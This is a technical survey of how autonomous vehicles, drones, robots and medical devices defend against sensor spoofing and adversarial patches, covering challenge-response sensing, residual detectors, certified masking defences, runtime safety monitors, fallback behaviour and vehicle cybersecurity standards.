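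A redundant sensor measures the same quantity as the main one, so a disagreement between them can reveal an attack. Identical sensors are a poor choice, especially when they share a power line. An attacker can add a rapid fluctuation to that line from a distance, through the cable. The voltage regulator smooths out most disturbances, but fast ones can get through to the sensors' amplifiers, which convert them into a false steady reading. If *x* is the true value, *v* the strength of the interference, and *k₁* and *k₂* the sensors' sensitivities to it, the readings are

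*y₁ = x + k₁v* and *y₂ = x + k₂v*

The difference between them is *(k₁ − k₂)v*, which is close to zero for identical sensors because their sensitivities are nearly equal. In a room at 20 °C, two identical thermometers might both read 25 °C, and a third would show the same. A thermometer of another design might read 21 °C, and the mismatch would reveal the attack but not the true temperature. Separate power supplies and regulators that reject fast fluctuations also help.

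Xiao and colleagues suggest building several transducers with different resonant frequencies into a single accelerometer, so that no single tone disturbs them all. This could cost less than adding more sensors to a drone, which requires changes to its circuit board and flight-control software. Two identical moving masses are not enough to protect a gyroscope, since some gyroscopes already have them to cancel ordinary vibration and are still vulnerable to ultrasound.

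The cost ratings in the next table come from Xiao and colleagues and cover only deployment. The table's rating for dummy sensors is the one they give to anomaly detection in general.

| Defence | What it acts against | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transducer with a narrower response | Signals outside the useful range | Signals inside that range | Low |
| Better filter | Fast interference | Interference that has already become slow | Medium |
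| More linear amplifier | Conversion of ultrasound or radio waves into slow signals | Aliasing in the digitizer | Medium |
| Shielding | Sound, light and radio waves from outside | Whatever enters through the necessary openings | Medium |
| Randomized sampling | Steady false readings caused by aliasing | Offsets that arise before digitization | Low |
| Dummy sensor | Interference that affects both circuits | Interference that affects only the real sensor | Medium |
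| Redundant sensors of different types | Attacks on one physical weakness | Coordinated attacks on several sensors | High |

### Challenge and response

Radar, LiDAR and many wheel-speed sensors are *active* sensors, which emit a signal and measure what comes back. An active sensor can test for an attacker by briefly going silent. PyCRA, short for "physical challenge-response authentication", introduced this method in 2015. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, describe an extended version. It works as follows:

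1. The sensor chooses a random moment and stops emitting for a few milliseconds or less.
2. A real object only reflects the sensor's signal, so its echo dies away.
3. If the sensor still receives a signal, something else must be emitting it, and the sensor raises an alarm.

The sensor's own signal takes time to fade, which could hide the attacker's. PyCRA therefore uses a model of the sensor's electronics to predict the fading signal *ŷ* and subtracts it from the measured signal *y*. It raises an alarm when the average of *(y − ŷ)²* during the silence exceeds a threshold. In one example, the sensor's signal took 35 milliseconds to disappear and the attacker's took only 2, but the difference still revealed the attack.

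PyCRA assumes that the attacker cannot stop transmitting instantly. Even an attacker who knows about the test and has a powerful computer must notice that the sensor's signal has stopped and then shut off a physical device, such as a coil whose magnetic field takes time to collapse. The sensor has to take enough measurements before the attacker's signal stops.

Shoukry and colleagues tested PyCRA on a magnetic sensor reading the toothed ring from a Mazda RX-7's wheel. At 10,000 samples a second, it reliably detected attackers who took 500 to 700 microseconds to stop. At 30,000 samples a second, 100 to 200 microseconds was enough. Either way, detection took roughly three to seven samples of the false signal. The researchers argue that any coil strong enough for the attack would take much longer than 200 microseconds to shut off.

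Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) showed in *Sampling Race* that this assumption does not hold for every sensor. They built PyCRA into a medical drop counter, which monitors the flow of an infusion, and bypassed it with a cheap microcontroller and a few crude components. An attacker who detects that the sensor has stopped emitting, and stops before its next sample, goes undetected. Drop counters generally use infrared light, and a light source can switch off far faster than a strong magnet. If an attacker could react within 1 microsecond, the sensor would need to take more than a million samples a second to detect the attack.

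The extended PyCRA tries to slow the attacker down with a *confusion phase*, in which the sensor emits a weak signal so that the attacker needs longer to distinguish a change in the signal from noise. Shoukry and colleagues prove that reducing the signal's amplitude by a factor of *β* multiplies the delay by *β²*, so cutting the amplitude to a third makes the delay nine times as long. But the weaker signal also makes the sensor's own measurement noisier, and an attacker close to the sensor has less noise to deal with.

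PyCRA also cannot detect every attack by silencing the sensor. A device that only relays the sensor's own signal stops transmitting when the sensor does, and an oddly shaped object that misleads the perception model produces only real echoes. Neither emits a false signal during the silence. Other active-sensor defences, such as LiDAR pulse fingerprinting, also use randomness but check the form of the returned signal instead.

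A passive sensor has no emission to interrupt, but its circuit can switch the sensor itself off. In a method that Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe, each measurement uses a new secret sequence of *n* bits and takes 2*n* samples. For each bit, the sensor is on for one sample and off for the other, and the bit determines the order. Samples should be near zero when the sensor is off and nearly equal to each other when it is on. To go undetected, an attacker must inject the false signal only while the sensor is on, which requires guessing all *n* bits. The chance of guessing them all is 2⁻ⁿ, or about 1 in 1,000 for ten bits. The method works against electromagnetic injection if the real quantity changes slowly compared with the sampling.

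### Predicting the next reading

A false signal that enters through the normal channel may pass every test of the sensor, but it may not match how the machine moves. Physics-based detection checks for this by predicting the next measurement and comparing it with the actual one. For example, a car travelling at 14 metres per second should be about 1.4 metres farther along a tenth of a second later.

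The rules behind the predictions are called *physical invariants*, which Akowuah and Kong define as properties that always hold for a physical system. For a vehicle moving in a straight line, a simple pair is

*new position = old position + speed × time*

*new speed = old speed + acceleration × time*

The detector runs these equations with the commands sent to the motors, brakes or steering, then subtracts the prediction from the measured value to get the residual *r*. A single large residual may come from a bump or a gust of wind, so many detectors accumulate residuals over time:

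*S = max(0, S + |r| − d)*

Here *d* is an allowance for ordinary errors. The total *S* grows while residuals are larger than *d*, shrinks when they are smaller, and never goes below zero. An alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a threshold. This is called a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test.

The next table shows four cases with an allowance of 0.2 metres, an alarm threshold of 1 metre and 10 updates a second.

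| Size of residual | Effect on *S* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m, every time | Stays at 0 | No alarm |
| 0.9 m once, then 0.1 m | Rises to 0.7 m, then falls to 0 | No alarm |
| 0.45 m, every time | Rises by 0.25 m per update | Alarm after 0.5 seconds |
| 0.2 m, every time | Stays at 0 | No alarm, however long it lasts |

In *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied physics-based detection to eleven drones and ground vehicles. Their *control invariants* describe how a vehicle should respond to its commands, including its controller's corrections. This method detected falsified sensor readings, falsified motor signals and altered settings in memory, with very little extra computation. An attacker might alter a setting without touching the software, for example by heating a memory cell, according to DroneBelow's (2018) article on the research.

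These invariants were linear, meaning that the equations used only fixed multiples of each quantity. A drone's motion is more complicated. Its upward acceleration is

*a = (U / m) cos φ cos θ − g*

where *U* is the total thrust, *m* the drone's mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, and *φ* and *θ* its sideways and forward tilt. Suppose a hovering drone tilts forward by 30 degrees without changing its thrust. The upward part of the thrust falls by 13%, so the drone starts to accelerate downward at about 1.3 m/s². A linear model fitted to level flight predicts no such change. To avoid a false alarm whenever the drone tilts, the detector needs a larger allowance, and an attacker can hide a false reading inside it.

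*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) replaced the linear invariants with the standard nonlinear equations for drones and cars. The twelve equations for a four-rotor drone are the same for every model except for values such as mass and arm length, which an engineer estimates once from flight recordings. The researchers also used CUSUM instead of adding up errors over fixed time windows. They report that their detector caught more attacks than the linear one, sooner and with fewer false alarms. It ran on a real drone and a model car with little effect on performance.

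Physics-based detection needs at least one sensor or command that the attacker hasn't altered, to compare with the false data. An attacker who controls the link in both directions may be able to alter them all. *Perfectly Undetectable Reflection and Scaling False Data Injection Attacks via Affine Transformation* (2024) describes attacks on mobile robots in which the controller observes no change. In a reflection attack, for example, the attacker could turn every "left" command into "right" and swap the robot's reported movements back. The robot would drive a mirror image of its route while the reports reaching the controller matched the controller's predictions. False power-grid readings can similarly pass a residual test if they fit the grid's equations.

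### How far an undetected attack can go

Even an attacker with less control can exploit imperfect predictions. Quinonez and colleagues point out that a drone with a perfect model of its own motion would not need sensors. Real models leave out gusts, worn propellers and shifting loads, so every detector has to tolerate some error. In a *stealthy attack*, the false readings stay within that tolerance.

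The last row of the table above is an example. Suppose the position estimate moves 10% of the way towards each new measurement, and the attacker always keeps the false position 0.2 metres ahead of the prediction. Each update then moves the estimate by

*0.1 × 0.2 m = 0.02 m*

At 10 updates a second, the estimate drifts by 0.2 metres a second. The residual never exceeds the allowance, so *S* stays at zero. After 10 seconds the estimate is wrong by 2 metres. It would take 4.5 seconds to reach a sideways error of about 0.9 metres, which Shen and colleagues considered enough to put a car off a local road.

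The same reasoning gives a limit for any attack on this estimator. If *K* is the share of the residual that the estimate absorbs and *h* is the alarm threshold, then over *n* updates without an alarm

*total drift ≤ K (nd + h)*

because the residuals cannot add up to more than *nd + h* without pushing *S* above *h*. With *h* at 1 metre, the limit after 10 seconds is 2.1 metres. The threshold contributes only 0.1 metres of this, however long the attack lasts, while the allowance contributes another 0.2 metres every second. Reducing the allowance is therefore the better way to limit a long attack. The calculation assumes that no other sensor corrects the estimate, and that the attacker knows the prediction precisely and can control the false reading just as precisely.

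In *Out of Control*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019) carried out stealthy attacks on simulated vehicles, a real drone and a real rover. Detectors based on control models monitored all of them but missed the attacks, which could make a vehicle crash or stray far from its target. The researchers added small false values, delayed signals, and timed attacks for changes of flight mode, such as from cruising to landing, when a detector designed for steady flight is less accurate. These experiments came out the year before the paper by Quinonez and colleagues, who believed that no earlier work on drones had considered stealthy attacks.

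A detection rate is a poor measure of protection against such an attacker, because it depends on which attacks the researchers chose to test. For example, one detector on the estimator described above might catch 99% of sudden jumps but have an allowance of 0.5 metres, while another catches 95% and has an allowance of 0.05 metres. Ignoring the small contribution of the threshold, a stealthy attacker could cause a drift of 5 metres in 10 seconds against the first detector but only 0.5 metres against the second. The second therefore gives much better protection, despite its lower detection rate. Designers can also use the maximum undetected error to work out how much error the planner must tolerate and how soon another check, such as a comparison with lane markings, has to intervene.

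*Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2017) reports false-alarm and missed-attack rates below 1%, with an average detection delay of no more than 0.40 seconds. The 20 experiments used a small laboratory robot and attacks such as signal interference, spoofing and physical damage. Some later detectors learn from data instead of relying on hand-written equations. For instance, *AVMON* (Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues, 2024) combines learned control invariants with predictions of the residual. Learning can make predictions more accurate, but the detector must still allow for some prediction error.

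The check that Nagata and colleagues tested in 2026 against LiDAR spoofing is also a residual detector. It caught nearly all the errors in simulation, but they had designed the simulated attacks to mislead the mapping software rather than to evade the check. The results therefore do not show how far an attacker could move the robot while keeping the check's score below its threshold.

### The burden of false alarms

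Designers cannot reduce the allowance to zero, because ordinary errors would then set off constant alarms. *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) describes the same trade-off for cars approaching a junction. A smaller allowance leaves less room for stealthy attacks, but disturbances and vehicles the system does not control make its predictions less certain.

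An error rate that sounds tiny can still be too high for a machine that checks its sensors many times a second. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces

*30 × 3,600 = 108,000 frames an hour*

If the detector wrongly flags one frame in 100,000, the car gets about one false alarm an hour. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driven two hours a day, would get more than 2,000 a day. A detector that runs 10 checks a second with a 1% false-alarm rate per check would raise 360 false alarms an hour.

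Nearly all alarms will be false if attacks are rare. Suppose a car is attacked once in every 10,000 hours of driving, which is probably far more often than any real car is. Even if the detector catches every attack, it will raise about 10,800 false alarms for each true one. Getting down to one false alarm per attack would require a false-alarm rate of about one in a billion frames. That rate is difficult to test directly because the test would have to cover many billions of frames.

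Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays detection. Requiring two flagged frames in a row would add only a thirtieth of a second. If errors in successive frames were independent, it would reduce the false-alarm rate from one in 100,000 to one in 10 billion, or about one false alarm in ten years of continuous driving. The real improvement would be much smaller, because errors usually last for several frames, as does the glare or rain that causes them.

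A detector can also adjust to the situation. *Intrusion Detection and Localization for Networked Embedded Control Systems* (2021) adds a layer that recognizes operating conditions and component failures that look like attacks. A car's detector might, for example, allow larger wheel-speed errors on ice. But an attacker who can make the car falsely detect ice can then introduce larger errors without being flagged. Other designs adjust their sensitivity to the time available, so a drone high above open ground can wait for more evidence than a car half a metre from the edge of its lane.

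The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the machine responds to them. Switching to a backup sensor for a few seconds may be harmless even if it happens every hour, but an emergency stop on a motorway is dangerous. If every alarm stops the car, an attacker doesn't need a convincing false reading to stop it, because an obvious one will set off the detector.

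## Robust perception models and safe fallback

Some false inputs will get past the sensor checks and reach the perception model. Developers can train the model to resist certain altered images, and they can sometimes prove that a small patch will not change its output. Neither method covers every image, so the machine also needs a safe way to act when perception fails.

### Adversarial training and its costs

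In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers to the altered images. For each batch, the developer searches for the most damaging change *δ* and then adjusts the weights *θ* to reduce the resulting loss:

*minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]*

The search has to continue throughout training because each update to the weights changes which alterations do the most damage. A ten-step search adds ten gradient calculations to each ordinary one, so training takes about eleven times as much computation. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) reduces this computation by attacking only the most informative images in each batch. It reports similar robustness, but only on two datasets of very small images.

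Adversarial training also makes a model less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with normally trained ones of the same or a similar design. The average loss of accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four benchmark settings, and was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. On average, the robust ImageNet models correctly classified 73.1% of ordinary images, but 46.7% when an attacker could change each pixel by at most 4 of its 255 brightness levels.

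*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites one explanation for this loss. Models rely partly on faint patterns that predict the label well in ordinary images but that an attacker can easily reverse. A model that stops using them becomes harder to fool but loses useful evidence.

Gentler adversarial training can reduce the loss of clean accuracy. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested two models that work out where a picture was taken. After three passes through the training data, standard adversarial training had lowered their clean accuracy by 9.5 and 6.9 points, compared with 2.2 and 1.4 for the gentler method. The standard method eventually produced the more robust models, but it lowered clean accuracy by at least 13 points.

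This drawback affects a car on every drive, whereas the benefit appears only during an attack. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. A model trained to resist faint changes to the whole image may still fail when someone puts a strongly coloured patch on a sign.

### Proving that one patch cannot change the answer

A certified defence gives a mathematical guarantee for a stated kind of attack. PatchCleanser, published in 2022, does this for image classifiers by *double masking*, which hides parts of the picture and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

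A mask-based defense against adversarial patches needs a set of masks such that every possible patch position lies completely inside at least one of them. For example, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses 36 masks of 9 × 9 pixels, arranged in a six-by-six grid, to cover every position of a 5 × 5 pixel patch on a 32 × 32 pixel image.

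To certify a clean test image, the tester classifies it under every pair of masks, including each mask by itself. With 36 masks, this takes 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 checks. If all 666 answers are correct, no single patch of the assumed size can change the result of the following procedure:

1. Classify the image under each mask separately. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every other mask in turn. If the answer never changes, return it.
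3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

Suppose an attacker puts a patch on a certified image. At least one mask covers the patch completely, so the masked image is the same as it would be without the patch. The model's answer for that image is therefore correct and stays correct under every second mask. A wrong minority answer cannot pass step 2, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct answer. The procedure therefore returns the correct answer whether that answer starts in the majority or the minority, even if the attacker knows the model and all the masks.

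### Certified accuracy and running time

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that pass this check. No attack within the stated limits can push the model's accuracy on the full test set below that share. The next table gives recent results for one square patch covering about 2% of the image.

| Defence | Images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, normal training | Traffic signs | 96.1% | 4.8% |
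| PatchCleanser, training with masks | Traffic signs | 93.7% | 60.0% |
| PatchCURE | ImageNet | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | ImageNet | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| CertMask | ImageNet | 84.5% | 75.5% |

Traffic signs are hard to certify because a mask over the centre can hide the digits that distinguish 30 from 80. Saxena and colleagues could not certify any of 651 speed-limit images with a smaller, normally trained model. Training the models on images covered by pairs of the defence's own masks raised certified accuracy without changing the proof. The results come from 2,000 test images and digital patches, not printed stickers.

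The PatchCURE and MRCert figures come from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The CertMask figure needs more caution. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses one round of masks, arranged so that several hide any given patch, and then applies a voting rule. Its theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that the vote always gives the right answer. If six masks hide the patch, the rule checks for an answer that appears exactly six times. An attacker might leave the correct answer in a seventh view and make most of the others wrong, and the rule would then return the wrong majority answer.

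Lyu and colleagues also say that the single round is faster, but their formula gives 1,176 masked copies of each image for the ImageNet setting in the table, compared with 666 in the traffic-sign example.

Masking is slow because the model has to run many times. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that an undefended model processed 191.7 images a second on a workstation GPU, while the most robust version of PatchCleanser processed 2.1. PatchCURE saves time by running the early part of the model once and masking its intermediate results. Its fastest version processed 189.9 images a second, but certified accuracy fell from 61.1% to 44.2%.

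Zhou and colleagues report that MRCert took 34 hours on one GPU to certify the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, or about 2.4 seconds per image. A car travelling at 14 metres per second covers 34 metres in that time.

### What the certificate leaves out

The guarantee depends on the assumed size and number of patches. Zhou and colleagues found that PatchCURE could not certify any of the 224 × 224 pixel images against two 48 × 48 pixel patches. A patch certificate also does not cover light projected across the whole sign or a film that distorts the camera's view.

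A car's vision system also cannot determine whether a sign is free of adversarial patches. If a patch has changed the prediction on the unmasked image, the predictions on some masked versions will differ from it, so an ordinary double-masking check does not certify the image even when the procedure recovers the correct label. MRCert uses up to four masks at once to certify some of these images. In tests with 32-pixel patches, it certified 24.8% of the images that an attack had caused to be misclassified, while PatchCURE certified none.

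*Certified detection* offers a weaker guarantee. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes it as ensuring that the defence detects every harmful patched version of a certified image. The machine gets a warning but not necessarily the correct answer, which may be enough if it has a safe fallback.

Most certificates apply to models that give each picture one label. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to pictures with several labels. For object detectors, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes ObjectSeeker, which can certify that a patch will not hide a particular object. Even when a pedestrian is detected, however, the estimated distance may be wrong, and a robot arm's next movement has no single correct label to check. Certifying these outputs would require proving a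 limit on how far an attack could change them, then proving that the machine can tolerate an error of that size.

### Checks across time, viewpoint and sensor type

A system can also compare a detection with other evidence about the same object. These checks cost less than certification but provide no proof.

- *Across time*, the software checks whether an object moves plausibly. It cannot simply reject anything that appears suddenly, because a real pedestrian may step out from behind a van.
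- *Across viewpoints*, it compares detections from different distances, angles or cameras. A sticker that works from far away may fail up close, which is why spatial memorization makes hiding attacks harder.
- *Across sensor types*, it compares measurements that depend on different physical effects. A picture of a person on a billboard may fool a camera, but it does not produce the LiDAR shape of a person standing in the road.

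PercepGuard, presented by Yanmao Man and colleagues in 2023, checks whether an object's label matches its movement. If the detector labels an object a person but its bounding box moves across the image like a car's, the system raises an alarm. They tested it against attackers who knew about this check and tried to make the label and movement agree. Adding the speed of the vehicle carrying the camera to the check made such attacks much harder.

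Sensors can agree and still be wrong, because one solid object can deceive several of them. In a review of 48 studies, Khan, Islam and Hasan list the lack of defences based on consistency between sensors among the field's main gaps.

Tests with standard attacks can make a defence look much better than it is. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.86% accuracy for an older filter, Localized Gradient Smoothing, against a well-known patch. But Zhou and colleagues say other experiments had already exposed the filter's weakness.

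### Runtime assurance: a simple controller in reserve

It is easier to check whether a car can still stop than to verify everything its perception model might do. The *Simplex* design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, uses this difference. It has three parts:

1. A complex controller, which may contain learned models, proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks whether the machine would remain inside a *safety envelope*, the set of conditions from which it can still avoid harm.
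3. If not, a simple and thoroughly verified controller takes over.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the main limit is the distance it needs to stop:

*d_safe = vt + v² / (2a)*

Here *v* is the speed, *a* the braking deceleration, and *t* the delay before the brakes act, including the time until the monitor's next check. At 14 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs

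*14 × 0.3 + 14² / (2 × 7) = 4.2 + 14 = 18.2 metres*

If a pedestrian is 25 metres ahead, the car can travel another 6.8 metres, or for about half a second, before the monitor must order full braking. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 28.7 metres to stop, so it is already too close. The monitor should therefore also limit speed. A car whose sensors have a range of only 25 metres on that road should travel no faster than about 13 metres per second.

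The monitor can block a dangerous command without identifying whether a sticker, a backdoor or a flipped bit caused the planner's error. To protect against faults in the main processor, it should run on separate hardware.

The monitor's weak point is the distance measurement. Suppose a delayed laser pulse adds 15 metres to the LiDAR's reading, and the monitor uses the same LiDAR as the planner. The monitor orders braking when the measured distance falls to 18.2 metres, but the pedestrian is only 3.2 metres away. The car travels 4.2 metres before the brakes act, so it hits her at full speed.

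A monitor therefore needs at least one measurement that the same attack cannot change, such as a radar distance. It also needs a margin for errors that the detectors might miss. If an undetected attack could shift the measured distance by 2 metres, the monitor should intervene at 20.2 metres instead of 18.2.

### Recovering after an alarm

Feng and colleagues define *recoverability* as the ability to detect, isolate and compensate for faults while a machine is running. They treat it separately from robustness because physical actions are often irreversible. To measure it, they suggest deliberately introducing faults and recording how often and how quickly fallback routines succeed.

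A typical recovery has four stages:

1. Identify the false sensor and exclude its readings. If two sensors disagree and nothing shows which is wrong, treat both as uncertain.
2. Estimate the machine's state from the remaining sensors.
3. Slow down or keep a greater distance from obstacles, because the new estimate is less accurate.
4. Restore the sensor once independent evidence shows that it is reliable again. Otherwise, stop, land or hand over control before the estimate becomes too poor.

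The second stage has a time limit because motion-sensor errors accumulate. If a car loses its position fix and relies on an accelerometer with a constant error of 0.1 m/s², after 4.2 seconds its position is wrong by 0.9 metres, enough to leave a local road. Stopping from 14 m/s takes 2 seconds with full braking at 7 m/s², but 4.7 seconds with gentle braking at 3 m/s². A car with no other way to track its lane would therefore have to brake harder than 3 m/s² or start braking before the alarm. Wheel sensors and a camera that can still see the lane markings would give it more time to stop.

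Handing over control also takes time. If a distracted driver needs five seconds to understand the situation, a car moving at 14 metres per second travels 70 metres in that time. The car must remain safe during that time, so asking the driver to take over cannot replace an automatic fallback.

A *fail-safe* machine can stop when something goes wrong, while a *fail-operational* machine has to keep performing its essential task. A car falls between the two because it can usually stop, but it still needs steering and brakes to do so, and stopping in a junction or on a railway crossing is dangerous.

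A drone cannot safely switch off in the air. If its motors stopped at 50 metres, it would hit the ground about 3 seconds later at roughly 31 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. It can still stay level and land without satellite navigation, though it may drift. Losing its motion sensors is more serious. The innermost control loop may need new data every 2.5 milliseconds, so it needs a backup sensor that is already running.

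Aircraft and ventilators cannot safely stop when a sensor becomes unreliable, so their fallback is a simpler version of the same task. An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, perhaps for hours. A ventilator must keep supplying air to a patient who cannot breathe unaided. If its flow sensor becomes unreliable, it can switch to a fixed breathing rate with a pressure limit and call staff, who can ventilate the patient by hand if necessary.

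### When stopping is the attacker's goal

An attacker may want to trigger the fallback. Zhang and colleagues treat needless hard braking as a physical harm in itself. If two cars are travelling at 14 metres per second and can brake equally hard, a following driver who takes one second to react needs a gap of at least 14 metres. With a gap of only 10 metres, the second car will hit the first. Repeated false alarms could also keep a delivery robot from working or block a street with stationary cars.

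The monitor's response should therefore depend on how much time is left to check. Suppose the camera detects a pedestrian 25 metres ahead and the radar does not. The car could brake at 3 m/s² for one second while it collects more evidence. It would travel 12.5 metres and slow to 11 metres per second. Stopping from that speed would take 11.9 metres, including the reaction distance, so the car could still avoid a real pedestrian. If there were no pedestrian, the car would have slowed without making an emergency stop.

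At 20 metres the car would have no time for this check and would have to brake fully. An attacker who can make a false object appear that close can still force a stop. Making the monitor ignore uncertain obstacles would prevent such stops but make attacks that hide real obstacles easier.

### Limits of embedded computers

Many machines are much less powerful than the GPUs in these experiments. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured about 0.07 seconds for one run of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on NVIDIA's small Jetson Orin Nano computer. At that rate, running 36 masked copies one after another would take 2.6 seconds, and running all 666 combinations would take 48 seconds. Processing several copies together would be faster, but probably not fast enough for emergency braking.

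PatchBlock is a much lighter defence. It divides the image into pieces, looks for those with unusual statistics, and simplifies them before the model processes the image. On the Orin Nano, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy under a standard patch attack from 3.05% to 66.0%. However, it carries no guarantee, and the tests used established attacks rather than patches designed to get past the filter.

Even this filter took 0.32 seconds per image, or 1.38 seconds for larger images in a person-detection task. PatchBlock runs on the main processor while the GPU handles the perception model, so the system can keep processing a steady stream of images, but each one still arrives late. In 1.38 seconds, the car in the braking example travels more than 19 metres, leaving less than 6 metres to stop.

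Energy is another constraint, especially for drones. PatchBlock used an estimated 15.8 joules to process a small batch of images on a laptop, compared with 48.9 for an older filter called Jedi. At one batch a second, PatchBlock would draw about 16 watts, which would noticeably shorten a small drone's flight.

*Certification* also means formal approval of a product for safety-critical use. Each retrained model may need new tests before the manufacturer can install it. A short, fixed monitor is easier to analyse and does not have to change with the model, which is a strong practical argument for the Simplex design. Cars and industrial machines may also stay in service for decades, with processors chosen before anyone knew of later attacks. Designers therefore need to leave spare computing capacity, or at least provide a fallback that does not depend on the latest perception defence.

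The choice of defences depends mainly on how quickly the machine must respond and whether it can stop safely.

| Deployment | Defences for perception | Independent evidence for the monitor | Response to an alarm | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with driver assistance | Checks across frames and between camera and radar | Radar distance and wheel speed | Slow if necessary and alert the driver | False braking and late handover |
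| Driverless car | Sign classifier trained with masks; checks across camera, LiDAR and radar | Separate distance sensor and processor | Slow, then stop in a safe place | Processing delay and blocked traffic |
| Small drone | Light image filter and checks against its own motion | Motion sensor of a different design, plus air pressure for height | Switch sensors, then land | Energy, weight and very little time |
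| Warehouse robot | Models trained for known objects; limits on permitted actions | Safety laser scanner or contact sensor | Stop immediately | Lost work from repeated stops |
| Aircraft | Comparison of different navigation sources | Inertial sensors and ground-based radio | Exclude the source and fly on to a runway | Fallback may have to last for hours |
| Ventilator | Checks on pressure, flow and their rate of change | Second sensor with separate wiring | Fixed breathing pattern and an alarm for staff | Treatment cannot pause |

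## Standards, law and security testing

A manufacturer that has hardened its sensors and added a fallback still has to convince regulators and customers that the machine is safe enough. It does this with methods from safety and security engineering, two fields that make different assumptions about why machines fail.

Safety engineers often estimate how frequently parts break. If two independent sensors each give a false reading in one hour out of 10,000, both will do so in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. Security engineers cannot multiply the probabilities this way, because they assume an adversary who wants both sensors to fail together and can choose the moment.

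Deceptive inputs fall between safety engineering and security engineering. When a sticker makes a car miss a stop sign, no part has broken and nobody has hacked a computer. A safety team may treat the sticker as vandalism, while a security team may treat the missed sign as an ordinary weakness of the model.

### What the road-vehicle standards cover

The main technical standards for cars come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) distinguishes three of them by the cause of the hazard. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds errors made by learned models. The table compares these standards with UN Regulation No. 155, which is law in the countries that apply it.

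| Instrument | Binding? | What it covers | What it requires on falsified inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No | Random hardware faults and systematic software failures | Nothing aimed at attackers, although its hardware checks may catch some induced faults |
| ISO 21448 | No | Systems that work as designed but not well enough, and foreseeable misuse | Analysis of ambiguous sensor data and perception errors, but not of an attacker's search for them |
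| ISO/SAE 21434 | No | Deliberate attacks | A threat analysis, in which the manufacturer has to identify the relevant attacks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Safety of learned models | Analysis of how a model's errors could make the vehicle fail |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Yes | Cyber threats to vehicles | A risk assessment that includes forged satellite signals and interference with sensors |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard partly by how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, but an attacker can create a rare situation on purpose. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers instead rate how feasible an attack is, for example by estimating the time, expertise and equipment it needs.

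Feasibility ratings can become outdated. Before 2025, an engineer could reasonably have rated LiDAR spoofing of a moving car as barely feasible, but the tests at 60 km/h make that rating hard to defend.

A threat analysis can also miss attacks that the engineers have never heard of. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) proposes linking the analysis to CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack methods. This would make the analysis more systematic, but only for attacks already in the catalogue.

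### False readings under UN Regulation No. 155

*UN Regulation No. 155* (UNECE, consolidated text, 2025) requires a manufacturer to have a certified cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment for a new type of vehicle before that type can be approved. It lists threats the manufacturer has to consider, including forged satellite-navigation messages, interference with sensors, and the use of a magnet to falsify a gearbox sensor's readings. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered the listed threats.

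However, the listed protections suit conventional hacking better than false readings.

| Threat | Listed protection | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Forged satellite-navigation messages | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered | Recorded genuine signals can pass this check |
| Interference with sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | A laser aimed at a LiDAR does not use remote access |
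| Magnet near a sensor | Prevent and detect unauthorized access | The magnet can change the reading without access to any data or software |

Elsewhere in the list, UNECE suggests comparing data from different sources, which would address false readings more directly, but only as something that could help. A manufacturer must still find another protection if a listed one is insufficient for a risk, so its duty to deal with false readings is stronger than it appears from the table.

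Altered road signs and adversarial patches are not on the list, but manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an authority could still ask about these attacks. A manufacturer might object that the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and that a sticker does not threaten those components. US hacking law is similarly unclear about whether tricking a machine counts as hacking.

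The manufacturer must carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" before approval, and the authority checks a sample of the protections on a vehicle. The regulation does not set a minimum number of trials or a maximum success rate for attacks.

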